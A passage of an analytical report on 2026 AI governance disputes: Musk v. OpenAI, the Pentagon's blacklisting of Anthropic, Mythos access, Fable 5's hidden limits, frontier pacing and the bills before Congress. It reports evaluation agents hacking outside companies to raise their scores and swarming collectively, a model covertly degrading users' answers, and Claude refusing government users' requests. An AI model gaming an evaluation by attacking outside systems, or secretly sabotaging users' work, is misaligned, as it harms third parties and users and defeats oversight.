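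A few other people might have standing. A director of the foundation could sue on its behalf, although most of its directors also sit on the corporation's board. Another donor could sue if they had attached a specific condition to their gift and discovered a breach recently enough. California's attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue. The Next Web says the verdict left open whether donors to nonprofit AI labs can challenge a conversion. Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled in January that Musk could, but her ruling does not bind other judges, and no appeals court has reviewed it.

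The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk was one of very few people with a plausible legal interest and enough money for a case of this size. But he was also a competitor, which made many people doubt his motives, and he waited too long to sue.

### The appeal and the antitrust claims

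Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The ruling is narrower than that, because a donor who sues in time can still make every argument Musk made.

As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether Musk had formally filed an appeal, and the Ninth Circuit was not known to have ruled. Despite its title, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports only that he had announced an appeal. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, wrote on 26 May that Musk's lawyers were preparing it. Parties in federal court usually cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim, unless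 the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them, and parts of this case were still pending. An appeal that xAI began in July is in a different lawsuit, over trade secrets.

Musk would face a difficult appeal because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, and when he should have known of his claims is mostly a question of fact. The advisory jury complicates the appeal slightly. Its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026), so the appeal would concern the judge's own decision. Musk's better chance is to argue that the judge applied the wrong legal test for when the time limit began. If he succeeded, the case would probably return to the trial court, which has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI breached a trust.

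His antitrust claims are closer to the dispute over concentrated control, because they concern whether OpenAI and Microsoft have used their alliance to keep competitors out. In July Gonzalez Rogers issued an order that could lead to a hearing of those claims, though Swift and Wilts note her scepticism about them in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (2026). If the claims are heard, the court would examine the alliance's effect on competition, and its ruling could help other developers get money and computing power. But the court would have no reason to consider whether more competition makes AGI safer.

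## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While Musk and OpenAI prepared for trial, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides what AI may do in war. Anthropic trained the model and the Pentagon used it, so each controlled something the other wanted. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether the government could exclude a company for insisting on limits to how its AI is used.

### Two restrictions in a military contract

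American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By the summer of 2025 Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own versions of Claude and looser rules than the public, and could use the model for offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

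In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but still wanted assurances about autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can legally buy location records on huge numbers of people, and AI could study far more of those records than human analysts could.

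The argument about reliability could stop applying as models improve. In June, Amodei proposed oversight of autonomous weapons used abroad, which is less restrictive than a ban.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had ordered in January that all its AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon was suggesting both that Claude was too dangerous to use and that it was too important to do without.

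### The ban

Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

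The main justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a recent operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

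Michael's most serious complaint was about a December meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. If his account is accurate, the proposal would have given Anthropic a say in live operations, even if the company never meant to use it that way.

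### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for classified work. Altman said the agreement respected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted use for "all lawful purposes", and the contract terms it published tied the limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared employees involved. After criticism, Altman admitted OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and the company and the Pentagon added a more explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

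Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site obtained and Lin's order quotes. He was attacking a rival that had just replaced his company, but he had a point about the contract, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies. The filters may be more useful than he suggested, because a company that filters live requests can block some of them. Anthropic, by contrast, delivered models that it could not alter or even observe in use. The Pentagon therefore seems to have accepted a supplier with more practical ability to interfere than the one it expelled. This suggests that it objected less to Anthropic's technical power than to the company's claim that it had a right to set limits.

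Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because one of the two laws allows challenges only in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Lin, in California, heard the challenge to Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the other law. She blocked all three within weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

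The 2010 law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this covers covert attacks, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. The evidence also undercut Michael's main fear, because the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it and Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once it is running on military systems. The government stopped defending that part of the memo and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model.

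That worry has some basis, because the Pentagon's tests might miss a secret loyalty or another well-hidden fault. But they might miss such faults in any supplier's model, including OpenAI's, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers said contractors could still use Claude in work for customers other than the Pentagon. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm.

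To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures. Lin found plenty of evidence that they were. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and Michael, in his memo, had counted its "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press as part of the risk. The Pentagon had worked under the same two restrictions for two years without calling them a danger. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers as president.

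Techdirt reported that Anthropic won a permanent injunction and that the judge set aside the designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals court ruling

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one.

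In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas applied a 2018 law with broader wording. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so a supplier could be a risk without any hostile motive. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

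The majority's main evidence was that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted. The majority added that the argument over the recent operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. It therefore considered Anthropic's influence over its models before delivery to be enough, even if the company had no way to interfere afterwards. Lin had given less weight to a similar incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

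Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who commit deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She objected that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it can enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable. This is a serious problem, because software licences routinely restrict what customers may do. Judges also often interpret a vague phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, which here include sabotage and malicious functions. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "adversary" in the 2010 law and "any person" in the later one.

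| | California court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What did it review? | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, it retaliated for public criticism | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
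| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the government had to hear it first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The two laws differ enough that both courts could have read them correctly. The courts' views on speech are harder to reconcile. Lin was judging a government-wide ban and two angry posts, while the appeals court was judging a narrower procurement decision. But the same officials took all of these steps within a week.

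### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) supports the company on the main legal point, arguing that what Congress said about the 2018 law conflicts with the dictionary definitions the majority relied on.

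As far as is known, the court had not decided on the request by early December 2026, so its September ruling still stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though, and federal appeals courts turn down most such requests.

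### The case for letting elected governments decide

Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop paying for a war, but no voter chose Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only outsider to file a brief for the government in the appeals court, makes a practical version of this argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) says that a company can criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

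The argument gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. If armed forces came to depend on AGI from two or three companies, those companies' terms of use would work much like laws that no legislature had passed. Many voters might welcome Anthropic's two restrictions but object to a company refusing to let its AI help defend an ally.

Suppose a president wants AI to monitor political opponents. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the government's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, possibly in secret. A court could overrule them, but only after someone had discovered the surveillance and shown a right to sue. An election might come too late, especially if the surveillance helped the president win it.

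The case before Judge Lin shows that this concern is real. She asked the government's lawyer whether the government could legally end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. But her court blocked the government-wide ban within a month, so an independent judge restrained the executive without any company having to withhold its technology.

### The case for suppliers that can refuse

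An AI supplier's refusal to allow certain uses might matter most if AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could disobey unlawful orders. Anthropic's two restrictions cover mass surveillance and the use of force without human decisions. A ruler without loyal staff would need AI for both. Amodei wants companies and governments to check each other for much the same reason.

Anthropic's refusal was a weak check. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it would probably have learned of a violation only through a leak. The Pentagon also found a willing replacement within hours. The more suppliers there are, the less any one refusal matters, which is a drawback of distributed control. If there were only one AGI developer, its refusal would be much harder to get around, but it would have alarming power over the state. Anthropic achieved no more than forcing the Pentagon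 to make its demand in public, where judges, journalists and employees of Anthropic's competitors could object.

A supplier can behave badly too. In 2022 Musk refused a request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He later said he did not want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not the decision was right, a businessman made it for a country fighting an invasion. The head of an AGI company could do something similar on a much larger scale, to protect investments in the enemy's country or to get a better contract.

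A bad supplier is much less dangerous if it can refuse only before a sale. A government then has time to find another supplier or to ask voters and legislators whether the company is right. Anthropic came close to this arrangement, because it could not switch off the models it had delivered, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor. By contrast, the phone call Michael described would have let the company decide during an operation.

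Congress could remove much of the disagreement by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Elected legislators would then be setting the rules, and "all lawful uses" would no longer include the uses that worried Anthropic. A supplier's refusal would still have some value if a president broke the law.

### What the courts left open

Neither court decided whether the military should use AI to choose targets or analyse Americans' data, and neither gave developers a right to have their terms accepted. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may pick whatever supplier it likes. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply decline to buy Claude.

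The courts also did not need to consider the Defense Production Act, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it. Whether the act lets a president force a developer to hand over an unrestricted model may be the most important legal question for AGI. If it does, the right to refuse a contract gives a developer little protection. If it does not, a company that reached AGI well before its rivals could keep it from the government.

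The September ruling strengthens the Pentagon's position in negotiations. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could threaten any of them with exclusion. The Pentagon would have to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the appeals court showed that it will give such findings considerable deference.

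The government's need for the best models limits how far it can use this power. In April, while the government was still fighting Anthropic in both courts, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy it.

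## Disputes over withholding models and slowing development

Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos to the public, so very few organisations could use the model when White House officials discussed working with the company on it in April 2026. Critics saw this as a way to keep powerful AI in fewer hands. They made similar accusations in June, when Anthropic planned to give rival developers weaker answers without telling them, and in September, when Amodei proposed that all frontier developers slow down.

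### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) gives the company's reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could write many of the attacks to exploit them without human help. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic expected other developers, some of whom might be less careful, to have similar models soon, and it wanted the people who maintain important software to repair the flaws before then.

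Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), four makers of chips and other hardware (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

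Altman called this "fear-based marketing" that served to keep AI with a smaller group of people. Later evidence has weakened the marketing charge. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. The figure comes from Anthropic, but several partners compete with it and could have contradicted it. Anthropic's prediction that the ability would spread also proved right in September, when an openly published Chinese model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks.

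Altman was right that the group was small. Anthropic chose its members, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in the company. A hospital or a small software firm would benefit from repairs to the products it used, but it could not use the model to check its own code. This is a real disadvantage, though there was a good case for starting with software that nearly everyone depends on. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted that case on the day of the announcement, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026) that the model's abilities might require giving the whole industry time to prepare.

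Anthropic soon loosened the restriction. In June it gave about 150 more organisations access, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as the first model of this class open to everyone. Fable has safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, which Anthropic relaxes for vetted users of Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the later versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. The public therefore gets most of the model's abilities, and security teams and life scientists can apply for the rest.

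This is the kind of staged access that some supporters of distributed control recommend, and it gave defenders about five months before anyone could download a comparable model. How much they gained depends on how many flaws they repaired in that time, not how many they found. The arrangement also left Anthropic to decide who belonged in each group. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do such work.

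The US government took over part of the decision before any such body existed. Export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 during the summer, and Anthropic restored it for some American organisations only after the government approved. Axios described this as improvised regulation by an administration that publicly favoured deregulation, and reported that officials intervened again over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

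### Hidden limits on Fable 5

Fable 5 came with a second restriction, which Anthropic disclosed in a 319-page technical document called a system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic would deliberately weaken Fable's answers when someone asked for help developing frontier language models, such as help designing AI chips or the systems that train models across many computers. It could do this by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it replied, or using a slightly retrained version. According to the system card, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

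Fable openly switched users to a less capable model when they asked dangerous questions about biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic treated AI development differently because recent models could speed up their own development. It already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and wrote that the new limits would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

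Hiding such a limit can make it harder to evade, because a user who sees a refusal can reword the request until it works, while one who gets a mediocre answer may not realise there is a limit to get around. But hiding it also seriously harms honest users. A researcher whose experiment fails would not know whether the idea was bad or the model had sabotaged the code. People working on AI safety often ask the same technical questions as people building rival models, so the limits could have spoiled safety research too. The limits affected only a small share of traffic, but people in AI research were the most likely to be affected.

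Goldman (2026) collects the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify "monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Willison, who had supported the restriction on Mythos two months earlier, opposed this one.

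Anthropic backed down within about a day. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that any such measures would be visible to users from then on.

The reversal ended the deception but not the restriction. Anthropic could still limit what rivals did with its model while keeping the unrestricted version for itself. Howard's complaint therefore still applied after the apology, as did the objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the decision was never Anthropic's to make. Anthropic's later 14-day wait before using a new model for its own capabilities research is only a small concession to Howard's point, because after two weeks it can do what its customers are not allowed to do.

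### When safety and profit coincide

Anthropic could sincerely fear AI that improves itself and also profit from being the only company allowed to use its best model for AI research. Both motives would lead to the same policy, so no one can tell from the policy which one produced it. Knowing the motive would not settle whether the policy was right either. International limits on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer were a good idea, even though DuPont, the largest maker of those chemicals, came to support them in the 1980s, when it expected to sell the substitutes.

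The same applies to the critics. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and had an interest in belittling its new model, but he was right that a small group had received it. Lambert works on open models, which benefit if people distrust closed ones.

Asking about a company's motive is less useful than asking whether a restriction reduces the danger, whether a milder one would work, and whether the company accepts a comparable limit on itself. The hidden limits on Fable fail at least the second test, because Anthropic replaced them with visible ones almost at once. The restriction on Mythos does better, because Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted, gave up sales to everyone outside the programme, and opened access as the safeguards improved. Motive becomes important when outsiders have to rely on the company's word, for example about how dangerous an unreleased model is, and independent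 testing reduces that reliance.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

By September Amodei wanted restraint to cover the whole industry. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation had hacked Hugging Face and other outside companies to raise their score. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman, until then a leading advocate of speed, said he felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Soon afterwards, in the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, employees of AI companies called on the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories.

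In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

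He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Every frontier developer would give independent evaluators the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, and would check compliance as well as they could.

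Amodei did not want developers to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now that models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he argued, an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. But he opposed democracies slowing down by more than their lead over China. His plan would therefore allow the least extra time if the race with China became close, when the pressure to cut corners would also be greatest.

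Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leaders responded within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. This was a sharp change for Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, and for Altman, who had accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing in the spring. But their agreement committed them to very little. Two months later, Leicht (2026) objected in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to enforce it, so supporters could promise benefits that would never appear and opponents could attack proposals that nobody had made.

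Altman was somewhat more specific in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), which quotes him as saying that AI progress would stay rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety checks and monitoring have real costs. OpenAI also said it would work with other frontier developers with or without government support. Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

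Commercial position explains some of these responses but not all. Meta has fallen behind the leaders and would have reason to resist a pact that kept it there. Musk's company also trails them, yet he endorsed the plan. He has a separate interest in Anthropic's success, because SpaceX rents computers to it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also provide for pacing the frontier generally and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors with little human involvement. He still considered an outright pause infeasible and undesirable. The announcement that Anthropic had delayed its next training run came with the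 essay.

### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks this is exactly why Amodei should not design the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that every proposal in Amodei's essay would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any of them once they got in its way. Karpf (2026) goes further in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the newsletter that introduced the article, saying that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned.

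Karpf's best example is pay. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator who works beside its staff and has the same skills, but earns a fifth as much, will eventually apply for one. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. Karpf compares the likely result to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose fraud at Enron, a client that paid it well. Bank examiners, by contrast, have legal authority.

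Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and in June he had called for them to have the power to block releases. The more serious problem is that Anthropic helps to write the rules that would bind it. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and arguably made it even harder, legally, to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

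Six weeks later Amodei publicly took a stronger line. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection from regulation would be unlikely to offer those terms. But it is hard to know how much of the change came from conviction and how much from criticism of the leaked draft. Anthropic's lobbying on bills will be better evidence than either essay.

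### Restraint or a cartel

Axios compared the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, although both would be better off if neither did. The following payoffs are invented, with developer A's listed first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each gain a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points when they could each have had 3 by slowing down. A pact that fined a developer more than one point for racing would make it worthwhile for both to slow down.

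Two companies that want to fix prices face the same payoffs. The table would still make sense if "slows down" were replaced with "keeps prices high" and "races" with "cuts prices". Developers' need for a pact therefore does not show whose interests the pact would serve. The table leaves out the public, which would lose from a price-fixing agreement but could gain a great deal from one that prevented a catastrophe.

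American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so a pact to slow development might need an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse". Critics can also cite Amodei's September essay, which says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei needed to reassure companies that they would not lose by cooperating, but a smaller competitor might read the phrase as a promise that the leaders would keep their positions.

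Whether a newcomer can catch up with the leader depends on what the pact limits. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability, a newcomer's scores 80, and each could gain 10 points a quarter. If the pact holds everyone at 100 until models at that level pass agreed safety tests, the newcomer catches up in six months. If it allows everyone 5 points a quarter, the leader is at 140 after two years and the newcomer is at 120, still 20 points behind. Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement might hold back the leader most, because the leader has the best AI for doing research, though that depends on details he has yet to settle.

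A pact meant for safety would have little reason to cover prices, customers or salaries, and an antitrust exemption could exclude them. Existing abilities should also keep getting cheaper, since slowing frontier development does not require companies to charge more for older models. If prices stopped falling soon after the leading companies signed, regulators would have good reason to investigate. Outside evaluators could check whether the companies used the extra time for safety work or just saved the money. It would be especially strong evidence of a safety motive if a leader kept to the pact when a rival was about to overtake it, and if members accepted penalties that outsiders could impose.

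On the day of the September essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the whole thing was "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic's delay to its next training run partly meets this challenge. OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026, and Altman told Fortune that the company had too much safety work to do, though it may also have had other reasons. A failure to slow down would not by itself prove bad faith, because in a prisoner's dilemma a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may keep racing until the others agree.

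### Four proposals in Congress

Many organisations outside the industry wanted to take the decision away from the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a letter to Senate leaders four days after Amodei's September essay (ARI, 2026). The signatories, who included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits, and scrutiny of models both before internal use and before release.

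By December, Congress had four main proposals that would let someone outside the companies stop a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. The magazine *Reason* described the fourth, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in November.

| Proposal and main sponsors | Who could stop a model? | What would developers face? | Status in early December 2026 |
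|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations and possible blocking of dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill; not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A licensing system, with approval needed before release | New bill; not law |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
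| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | Congress, by banning the technology; the bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September; not law |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could presumably go ahead unless the regulator objected. Under the MONITOR Act, it would need approval, so a regulator could stop a model just by not answering. That is safer if officials are slow or short of staff, but it also gives them more power over a company they dislike. The Commerce Department answers to the president, and in August a federal judge found that the same administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A hostile government could delay one developer's licence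 while it approved a rival's. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would make this harder. The FRONTIER Act has no binding standards, which could leave developers with less to cite when they challenge a decision, even though it may seem to give them more freedom.

Licensing the release of models would not by itself deal with what companies do in private. A developer could keep a model unreleased and use it to build the next one, the process that worries Amodei most. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside companies and letting officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It is also the closest to his own plan, except that a government would be in charge. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in September Amodei feared a swarm that could take over the internet within a year.

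The ban would leave officials the least discretion, since no developer could get permission to build superintelligence by being careful or well connected. This makes it hard to portray as a favour to incumbents, who would all be barred from building what they are racing to build, although it might also protect today's leaders from being overtaken. The difficulty is defining what to ban. *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalise AI already in use, and a list of precursor traits broad enough to stop superintelligence in time might well do so. The ban would also apply only in the United States unless other countries passed similar laws, so people who fear a Chinese lead more than an American accident will not accept it.

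None of the four would necessarily have changed who received Mythos Preview in April. The power to block a release does not by itself let a government make a company share a model it is withholding. The first three would have given officials a say in whether Fable 5 was safe enough for the public. To prevent something like Fable 5's hidden limits, legislators would probably need a separate rule requiring companies to tell customers when they weaken an answer.

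Congress has moved slowly on these bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on its AI bills, including Sanders's. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, as Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, but President Trump could veto what they pass. Casar has already named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the new Congress.

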